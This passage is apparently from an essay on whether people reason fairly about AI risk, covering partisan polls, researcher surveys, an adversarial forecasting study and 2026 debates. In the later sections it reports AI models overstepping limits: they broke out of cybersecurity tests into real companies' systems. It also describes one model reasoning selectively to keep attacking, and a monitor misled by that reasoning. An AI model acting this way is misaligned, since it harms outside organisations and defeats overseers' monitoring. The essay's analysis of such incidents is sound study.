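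The parties have argued about jobs and markets for generations, so voters can apply existing opinions to AI's effects on both. They have no similar party debate to draw on when they think about an AI system that people can't switch off, which may be why loss of control divides them less. Dolan says voters tend to adopt their leaders' views on new issues like this. That may be true, but a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish voters who adopted their party's view of AI from those who chose the party because they already shared its outlook.

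### Why polls can't show motivated reasoning

If later polls confirm that Republicans became less worried about AI after September 2026, they may have wanted to agree with Trump, but they may also have treated his opinion as information. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both think there is a 60% chance that AI seriously threatens humanity. The Republican believes that Trump is twice as likely to call the danger a hoax if it isn't real as if it is. When he calls it a hoax, her odds should fall from 3:2 to 3:4, which is a 43% chance. The Democrat believes that Trump would say it either way, so he stays at 60%. They now differ by 17 points, although neither wanted a particular answer. At least one of them has misjudged Trump, but that is a different mistake from motivated reasoning.

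A party's average can also change because people join or leave the party. If 66 out of 100 Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and 10 of those 66 leave the party, the share falls to 56 out of 90, or 62%, without anybody changing their mind about AI. Few people switch parties over a summer, but many more could have done so between Pew's 2021 and 2025 surveys.

Some Republicans may also answer strategically to help their party, as participants in Campbell and Kay's climate experiment may have done. In a poll, this would look just like a change of belief.

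Agreement between the parties doesn't prove that people are reasoning well. If Republicans played down the danger because they disliked regulation, and Democrats played it down equally because they disliked the executives who warn about it, a poll would show no gap. Comparing results by party also wouldn't reveal motives that cut across party lines, such as owning shares in an AI company or fearing for one's job.

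Interviewing the same people repeatedly would solve the problem of changing membership. Annenberg already has answers from more than 1,200 people from the spring and summer of 2026. If it asked them again, it could see whether Republicans who approve of Trump changed their minds more than those who don't, and whether they changed their view of the danger or only of how fast to go. Researchers would still need an experiment, such as a version of Little and Nunnari's order test, to distinguish wanting to agree with Trump from trusting his judgement.

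## Do experts' judgments follow their interests, and do they change?

Voters who have never read an AI safety report may adopt a politician's opinion. AI researchers can judge much of the evidence for themselves, but they also have more at stake, because their salaries and reputations depend on AI. If interests shape expert opinion, we would expect researchers at AI companies to judge the danger differently from researchers elsewhere. Another question is whether experts who disagree revise their estimates after weeks of hearing each other's arguments.

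### What AI researchers expect

More than half of the 1,580 researchers in a survey that Alexander cites gave at least a 10% chance that AI would either wipe out humanity or severely and permanently disempower it. Alexander adds that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. All the respondents had published at top AI conferences or in top AI journals. The survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is the 2024 round of a series that Katja Grace has led since 2016.

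Grace and her team use almost the same questions and methods in each round of their survey. For the 2023 round, which she describes in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues. That was about 20,000 people, and 15% took part. They gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk in the invitation.

With a response rate that low, the sample could still be unrepresentative. Suppose half of respondents give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but worried researchers are twice as likely to answer as the others. The true share would then be a third, or a quarter if they were three times as likely to answer. The exact share is uncertain, but worried researchers would be a small fringe only if the difference in response rates were enormous.

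Grace's best evidence against such a bias comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate in 2023 was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, and they are unlikely to have taken a fifteen-minute survey out of concern about AI risk. But an estimate from someone who has barely considered a subject isn't worth much. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the 2023 round, guessed that many people put 5% to mean "small chance, don't know".

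In the 2023 round, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction also varied from 38% to 51% depending on the question's wording (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). The 2024 figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers have become more worried.

In the summer of 2024, University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers about the benefits and risks of AI. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks, while 9% saw more risks than benefits. The survey also asked, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded from the answers that researchers are not concerned about an existential threat from AI (RAI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*).

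Experts can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think catastrophe is possible. Someone who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance of enormous benefits can honestly say that the benefits are greater, and may still name misinformation as their main worry because it is already happening. In Grace's 2023 survey, 68% thought that human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, and nearly half of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The London survey had a response rate of only 4%, according to Grace.

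Grace has interests too, and she responds to the suspicion that her team might slant the survey to please funders who worry about AI. She says that money for this kind of work is easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying participants so that a wider range of people respond. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias and then reintroduce it.

### Stakes and selection

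In 2023 Grace found median estimates of at least 5% in both industry and academia. This counts against the charge that the danger is a sales pitch, because if it were, one would expect academics to be nearly unconcerned. Interests could still have an effect, since they may push estimates both up and down. An engineer at an AI company might gain from alarm that makes the product look powerful and lose from alarm that leads to regulation, and the two could cancel out in a median. Academics have interests too, since some hope for a job at one of the companies and others depend on AI safety grants.

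Researchers' reasons for entering the field may matter more than who employs them. The same commenter pointed out that being an AI researcher "selects for thinking AI is promising". Imagine 100 talented students, 40 of whom think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If 20 of those 40 refuse to work on AI because of the danger, and 15 of the other 60 stay away because they think it is overhyped, worried people will make up 20 of the 65 who join, or 31%. But if all 40 join in the hope of making AI safer, and 30 of the others stay away, the share will be 57%. In both cases the share differs from the original 40%, even though nobody has changed their mind or reasoned badly. We therefore can't tell from a survey of AI researchers what equally informed people outside the field would think.

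Professions also teach habits that have little to do with money. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic writes that AI researchers earned a bad reputation by overpromising before the "AI winters", and afterwards came to value rigorous results over predictions. This caution could come from the wish Baum described to protect the field, or from experience, and it would look the same either way. The author adds that some researchers now say AI will surely surpass people at every cognitive task soon, but "otherwise seem to live their lives as before". Answering a survey doesn't require researchers to act on their estimates, and some may not believe them strongly enough to do so.

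Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. Few university researchers can afford to train such models, so a slowdown would do them little harm and might even help them catch up. Their support for one may therefore be less contrary to their interests than it looks.

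Employees of the leading companies have more to lose. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that progress could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing required little of them. They also complained that no company can realistically slow down alone. People in a race would say this if they were sincere, but also if they wanted the government to restrain their competitors.

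Former employees have fewer reasons to protect their former company. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023, which they describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose 22 participants who disagreed strongly about AI risk. The sceptical group had two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The concerned group had 11 experts, recruited through the effective altruism movement and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

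Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or the world economy tiny for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, they read, forecast and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

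| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Odds at the start | Odds at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 832 |

Nearly all the change in percentage points seems to have come from the concerned group, but the two groups moved by similar amounts in odds, the measure that evidence multiplies. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter and the sceptics' rose by a fifth. Argument contributed little to even this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4.

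Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the groups had engaged properly, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who compared the summaries noticed that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's first point, that humanity's survival "requires many things to go right". The same framing separated Soares's estimate from Carlsmith's in Herd's comparison, so the sceptics may have missed something that affects an estimate a good deal.

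### Why honest people might barely move

Like the imaginary Ana and Ben, the two groups could interpret every new finding the same way and still disagree for a long time. At the end of the study, the concerned group's odds of a catastrophe were about 208 times the sceptics', and evidence they interpret the same way would leave that ratio unchanged. Suppose five independent findings arrive, each three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The median sceptic would go from 0.12% to 23%, roughly where the concerned group is now, while the concerned group would go from 20% to 98%. The gap would grow from 20 percentage points to about 76.

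Besides, the participants mostly exchanged arguments, many of which they had probably taken into account already.

The groups also agreed about more than their estimates suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40% respectively, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make most people's lives miserable. They disagreed mainly about speed. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

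Those dates reflect different assumptions about the world. The sceptics tended to assume that it changes slowly. The concerned group started from the idea that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. Eight weeks of discussion was unlikely to settle which assumption is better.

Stubborn people could have produced the same results. A sceptic who puts the danger in 2450 never has to face evidence that the date is wrong. A concerned participant who trusts long theoretical arguments, which the sceptics distrusted, can always fix a step that fails. One reader of a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, asked whether the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only for AI, the reader wrote, may be "special pleading". Another reader replied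 that anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because there is no track record. That explains why the concerned group relies on theory, but it doesn't make long arguments about the future more reliable.

One of the commenters also thought the two sides had unequal motives, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by going from 0.1% to 2% or 3%. This underrates what the superforecasters had at stake. They built their reputations on forecasts that start from how often things have happened before, and going to 3% would mean admitting that this method had misled them by a factor of thirty. The concerned group also had a strong reason to want to be wrong, since they thought AI might kill them.

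Dislike of regulation seems a poor explanation for the sceptics' low estimates, at least among those Rosenberg and colleagues quote. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most people should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. People who doubted the danger to avoid regulation would not have said this. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much of the remaining disagreement comes from explicit arguments, worldviews that are hard to put into words, or motivated reasoning.

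### Newcomers at a lecture

An hour can change people's estimates more than eight weeks did, if the arguments are new to them. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to an event at Harvard to hear Nate Soares argue that advanced AI threatens human extinction. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics educator who raised objections, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded.

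| How much people had heard of the arguments | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had similar estimates beforehand, so their starting points don't explain the pattern. A simple explanation is that the newcomers were counting these arguments for the first time and the experts had counted them years ago. In that case the experts were right not to move, and their stillness says nothing about whether they are stubborn. (Only two of the ten moved at all, which is too few to show that experts tend to become less worried.)

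The newcomers' response is harder to judge. A fair-minded person who hears a good argument should shift towards it and also expect objections they haven't heard yet. But the newcomers became surer of their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who helped write the study. A similar event with a sceptical speaker would show whether newcomers are as easily persuaded in the other direction.

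The audience was also unusual in that its median estimate was already around 50% before anyone spoke, ten times the median AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. In Field's survey, by contrast, experts who read a short warning hardly changed their opinions.

### What each side said would change its mind

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates as much as possible. The sceptics' best cruxes were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways, while the concerned group's were about alignment and the progress of research on it. Much of what would reassure one group would therefore not sway the other.

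Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the strength of a fairly good crux with two imaginary participants.

| Participant | Estimate now | Chance that the crux event happens | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical | 1% | 20% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

For the concerned participant, the event would be good news, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment. She would drop a long way if it happened, but she thinks it unlikely, and if it didn't happen she would become slightly more worried. Weighted by their probabilities, her two possible future estimates average out to the one she has now:

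0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

Bayes' rule requires this of everyone. A person who expected to be more worried next year, on average, should be more worried already.

One crux for both groups was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown without help. The sceptics weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments for this but said that a demonstration would move them. The concerned group would worry less if several more years of progress produced no such finding. Yet learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's economic effects and progress in many of its capabilities, which take up much of the public debate, were weaker cruxes.

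The break-outs of summer 2026 are closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything they could have seen in 2023. Getting into another company's computers is different from copying oneself and resisting shutdown, so a sceptic could accept that the incidents happened and still wait for the METR question to resolve. But someone who had promised to take demonstrations seriously would need to explain why these incidents didn't change their view at all.

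Both groups also found it highly informative to know whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a shift among trusted colleagues would mean that surprising evidence had turned up. Relying on peers this way is sensible for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, the group can fail to change its view despite evidence that would have persuaded each member alone.

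### Forecasts that were too low

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked earlier forecasts by experts and superforecasters and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had expected in 2021. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 round.

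The worried experts' forecasts were too low, which counts against the suspicion that they exaggerate what AI can do to frighten people. The sceptics' forecasts were also too low, and wishful thinking about the danger could have led them to expect slow progress. But wishful thinking can't explain why the worried experts made the same kind of mistake. Both groups were probably extrapolating from years in which AI had improved more slowly.

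Everyone may also have shared a different bias, giving new evidence too little weight. Honest forecasters can't predict which way they will revise their estimates, so repeated revisions in the same direction suggest this bias. The pattern would have to appear across several independent questions, because a single surprise, such as a sharp rise in investment, could make every forecast about AI too low at once.

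Asking the same people repeatedly makes such a pattern easier to detect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a project that surveys computer scientists, economists, technologists and members of the public every month. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert at launch gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader disputed whether this summary matched the answers. In April and May 2026, the panel returned to the timing of rapid progress in a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

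People who underestimated AI's abilities may still be right about whether anyone will lose control of it. A system that solves harder mathematics problems is not necessarily harder to switch off. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration had said beforehand that progress in many capabilities would not much change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. The forecasting errors are more relevant to how quickly the sceptics expect change. Someone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450 because the world usually changes slowly has less reason than in 2023 to assume that this will be true of AI.

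## Do commentators judge welcome and unwelcome evidence by the same standard?

Commentators on AI leave a public record of which studies they praised and which they criticized. A reader can check that record for bias with a reversal test, by asking whether the commentator would have accepted a study with the same method but the opposite result. In the follow-up to the capital punishment experiment, asking this question removed the bias.

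Julia Galef, who used to run workshops on reasoning, proposes a "selective skeptic test", in which people ask themselves how they would judge a piece of evidence if it supported the opposite conclusion. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022) describes how she tried it on herself while writing a book against "soldier mindset", the habit of treating an argument as a position to defend. She had come across a study claiming that soldier mindset makes people successful, looked for flaws in its methods and found plenty. Then she realised that if the study had found the opposite, she would have put it in her book. She went back over the studies she had planned to cite and dropped most of them, apparently because they were flawed too.

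The test is harder to apply to other people, because we have to guess what they would have said about a study that doesn't exist. The guess is more reliable when two real studies used similar methods and reached opposite results, or when a single report contains facts that support each side.

One result can also be more informative than its opposite. Suppose testers try to get a model to do something difficult. If the model has the ability, they have a 60% chance of getting it to succeed, and if it doesn't, they have a 1% chance of wrongly recording a success. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 60 (60% against 1%), and a failure about 0.4 (40% against 99%). If Ben starts out 50% confident that the model has the ability, he should go up to 98% after a success but only down to 29% after a failure. He would not be biased for reacting more strongly to the success, provided he would do so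 whichever result he was hoping for.

### Puzzles, programmers and proofs

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave puzzles to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and made the puzzles steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models coped with moderately hard puzzles, but beyond a certain difficulty they got almost none right. As they approached that difficulty, they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

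The paper affected how urgent regulation seemed, though it wasn't about regulation. Gary Marcus discussed it that month in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, where he wrote that anyone who saw large language models as a direct route to AI that transforms society for the good was "kidding themselves". He still wanted AI regulated, as he had told the US Senate in 2023. An opponent of regulation could use the same paper to argue that laws to prevent people losing control of AI were premature.

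Alex Lawsen, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied with a short comment that listed an AI model as co-author. He pointed out that some of the puzzles about ferrying people across a river had no solution, yet the models scored zero for not solving them. He also argued that the longest answers exceeded the limit on the models' output. Many people shared the comment, presumably without checking the mathematics, before Lawsen explained that he had meant it partly as a joke and that it contained mathematical errors.

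Part of the collapse may come from the way the puzzles grow. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and one wrong move spoils the answer. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right would finish 8 disks (255 moves) about 77% of the time, 10 disks (1,023 moves) about 36% of the time, and 15 disks practically never. So a sudden collapse doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated some of the tests for their 2025 paper, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, and their results gave both sides some support. Models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers, as long as a solution existed. But they still had trouble with towers of around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for the moves in small batches.

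If Apple's researchers had reported that the models solved every puzzle, sceptics would probably have objected that the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so the models could have memorised the solution. The enthusiasts who complained that puzzles have little to do with useful reasoning would probably have praised the same puzzles as a clean test. Both objections are reasonable, and both apply to the paper Apple published.

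A month later, METR released a result at least as welcome to sceptics. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. With so few people, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

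The finding that AI tools slowed good programmers down counts against one argument for slowing AI development, which is that AI will soon speed up its own progress. Four months earlier, METR had published evidence that supports this argument. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Anyone who relied on one of these results and dismissed the other because it came from METR would fail the reversal test. Better reasons for preferring one result include that real projects are messier than test tasks, or that the study of programmers had only 16 participants.

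Later data suggested that the slowdown was specific to early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported that programmers from the original trial who took part again were about 18% faster with AI, although the plausible range ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought the real gain was probably bigger, because many programmers no longer wanted to submit tasks they might have to do without AI.

David Sacks's statements allow a clearer test of consistency. In August 2025, while he was Trump's AI adviser, he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were instead close in performance. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2025, mainly because of its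 growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that month that the warnings were a psyop. He could fairly reply that no company has left the others behind yet. But if he took slow self-improvement as evidence against the doomers, he should accept that the later speedup supports them, and say how strongly.

By November 2026, people could support opposite views of AI's abilities by citing one result and leaving out another. That month AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. On 17 November the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Its staff had given six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged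 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people.

A commentator can make AI sound superhuman by mentioning only the proof, or like a weak junior employee by mentioning only Epoch AI's results. The two findings don't conflict. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, but a research report has no answer key. Kapoor and colleagues had described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these two kinds of task a week earlier.

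A sceptic who cites Epoch AI's test might well have objected to a pass on the grounds that one small organisation had marked work from its own office, and that objection applies equally to a fail. Staff who grade a machine on their own jobs may also prefer it to do badly. If AI had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the failure would have been weak evidence, since the best mathematicians had failed for over 160 years. An enthusiast would therefore have been right to dismiss a failure and can still count the proof heavily, but can't treat the proof as evidence that AI is good at everything else.

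### The intrusions during safety tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records and, on 30 July, published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The report describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests asked the models to break into an imaginary target and find a piece of hidden information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misconfiguration.

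In that report, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, including that OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw, while Claude had used access that was already open.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew much of this interpretation. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements when judging what they believed. It found two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing a task, and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

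Anthropic's method of finding this bias resembles an experiment on motivated reasoning. In the worst incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers showed each piece of evidence it had encountered separately to fresh copies of the same model that were not partway through a task. The fresh copies were much more likely to interpret the evidence as coming from a real system. Because the model and the evidence were the same, the difference must have come from the context, which included everything the original had done towards its goal. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on.

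The September assessment contains plenty for either camp to quote.

| Subject | Sounds alarming | Sounds reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned | The models had instructions saying they were in a simulation, and a misconfiguration put them online |
| Aims | The models would harm outsiders to finish a task | They stuck to the task, did not coordinate with other agents and did not hide what they had done |
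| Response to evidence | Mythos 5 carried on despite strong signs that its targets were real | It stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, and another model stopped without any prompting |
| Newer models | In a re-creation of the incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30% of the time | Mythos 5 had done so about 80% of the time |
| Safeguards | Tests before release gave no warning, and one kind of monitor would have missed the worst incident | Filters that ship with a released model would have blocked the three main incidents |
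| Scale | Anthropic's first search missed an incident | A search of about 481 million records found no others as serious |

Several of these facts need qualification. When researchers re-ran the model that had stopped by itself, it usually continued its attack, so it may have stopped only by chance. The 30% figure comes from a simulation in which the models first stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as unreal, which is a problem for anyone who relies on reading that reasoning.

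Anthropic's September report is more reliable than its July one because it used better methods, including the re-runs and an examination of the model's internal activity. That would be true even if the reports' conclusions had come in the opposite order. Anthropic's interests don't settle which report to trust. In July, the company was preparing to sell shares and had an obvious reason to blame a configuration error. By September, it was calling for a coordinated slowdown, and one reason given in the assessment was the unsettled state of alignment science, so the more alarming reading suited it too. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate, with access to employees and records.

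### September 2026, day by day

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. By 25 September his posts had 173 million views, according to Johnston. One person can account for several views. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the warning became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger backed him. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treated this admission almost as a threat.

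On 12 September, Amodei published his call to pace the frontier, citing faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. He argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then so weak that using the extra time to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to his call.

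Trump replied on Monday 14 September with six posts. AFP, in *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), reports that he called the fear of an AI takeover "even wilder" than the investigation into his links with Russia, and accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". That day he also phoned a technology conference during an interview with Jensen Huang and, as Basu reports, assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

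Attacks on safety groups followed almost at once. On 15 September, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) described leading voices in the administration turning on effective altruism. Two days later, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, and *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) drew attention to who backs the organisations warning about AI. On 21 September, *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (Foundation for Freedom Online, 2026) likened people who want to put safety evaluators inside AI companies to a "censorship industry". By 24 September, Trump's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

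Not all the attacks came from opponents of regulation. On 17 September, Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nobody should trust Amodei to set the pace, since his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. But he agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse ("Yes, absolutely"), and he called unregulated competition a recipe for the worst outcomes. Karpf judged the claim separately from his distrust of Amodei, which most participants did not do that month.

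Trump's position also moved slightly. Lind quotes a 19 September post in which he promised to watch over the industry and look for "BAD" using existing criminal and civil law. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that critics of the administration called the attacks on effective altruism a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. In November, Amodei (2026) continued his argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he set out principles for legislation.

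### Which facts people repeated

Most of the well-known commentary was about OpenAI's incident, perhaps because it came first and sounded more dramatic. The table shows how four writers used the test incidents in September and what each conceded.

| Writer | What they stressed | What they conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, concerned | The agents acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and attacked targets unrelated to their task | Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal |
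| Newport, sceptical | OpenAI removed restrictions and ran "reckless" experiments | More "cyber mayhem" is likely if the companies carry on |
| Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, sceptical | The fallout was "exceptionally limited" and safety groups' reporting arguably too dramatic | Agents might one day escape and roam the internet |
| Bode, sceptical | Hacking software did what its makers had programmed it to do | Automated cyberattacks have become frighteningly fast |

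All four made some concession, so none of them ignored the other side's evidence entirely. The sceptics differed from Amodei mainly over what the incident was evidence of. Newport attributed it to negligent people, while Amodei took it as a sign that the machines were dangerous. Newport described the test area as "poorly fenced" without mentioning that the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Amodei called Anthropic's own incidents similar but less severe, and did not mention the misconfiguration in that passage.

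Amodei argues from the incident that more capable agents with the same level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. To apply the reversal test, suppose the agents had refused to attack anyone. He would hardly have concluded that much more capable agents will be safe. He could defend the difference, because one failure is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but one success doesn't show that it always works. Anthropic had been less careful with good news in July, however, when it drew "cautious optimism" partly from its newest model having stopped by itself. It did warn at the time that three incidents were too few to show a trend, and the re-runs later suggested that this warning was right.

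Bode's explanation has a different weakness. If the software had left the outside systems alone, he could equally have said that it did what its makers had programmed it to do. A statement that fits every result equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence about the danger either way. He may mean something narrower, that the models were only carrying out instructions to hack, but nobody had instructed Claude to attack a real company. People who fear AI can make the same mistake in reverse. Some suspect that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test, and sometimes they are right. But if they explained away all good behaviour this way, no safety test could reassure them.

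Sharp accuses AI's leaders of holding evidence to a double standard. He writes that they amplify "every bit of evidence that seems to confirm their thesis" without qualification, and he blames confirmation bias for nearly a decade of alarm about harmless technology. His best example is GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards, which OpenAI at first withheld in 2019 as too dangerous to release. He also cites Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs.

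Past false alarms are a fair reason to discount new warnings. But a fair judgment of forecasters also counts what they got right, and Sharp does not weigh the false alarms against the forecasts of AI progress that turned out too low. His own side has also been wrong. In a comment on Newport's essay, which says that superintelligence is many key innovations away, one reader recalled a reasoning test on which the best models had scored under 2% early in 2026 and which they had solved by September. Sharp is also quicker to accept reassuring sources. He calls the safety groups' reports overdramatic, yet he answers the fear of an attack on the banks with the assurance that most large institutions keep backups offline. A reader as suspicious of that assurance as Sharp is of METR would ask how many of those institutions have ever tried to restore everything at once.

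### Following the money in both directions

The reversal test still works when people attack the source of a piece of evidence. Foundation for Freedom Online objects that METR's chief executive has supported open borders and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government. Neither fact has any obvious connection with whether an AI model broke into a computer. If METR's leadership makes its findings worthless, then its 2025 trial, which found that AI slowed programmers down, must be worthless too.

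Galef's book includes a much older case of this double standard. When French officers suspected Alfred Dreyfus of spying for Germany in the 1890s, one handwriting expert matched his writing to an incriminating document and a second disagreed. The officers investigated the background of only the second expert, whose answer they didn't like, and disregarded him when they discovered that he had connections to Jewish bankers. Quillette quotes Galef's view that the officers had not set out to frame an innocent man.

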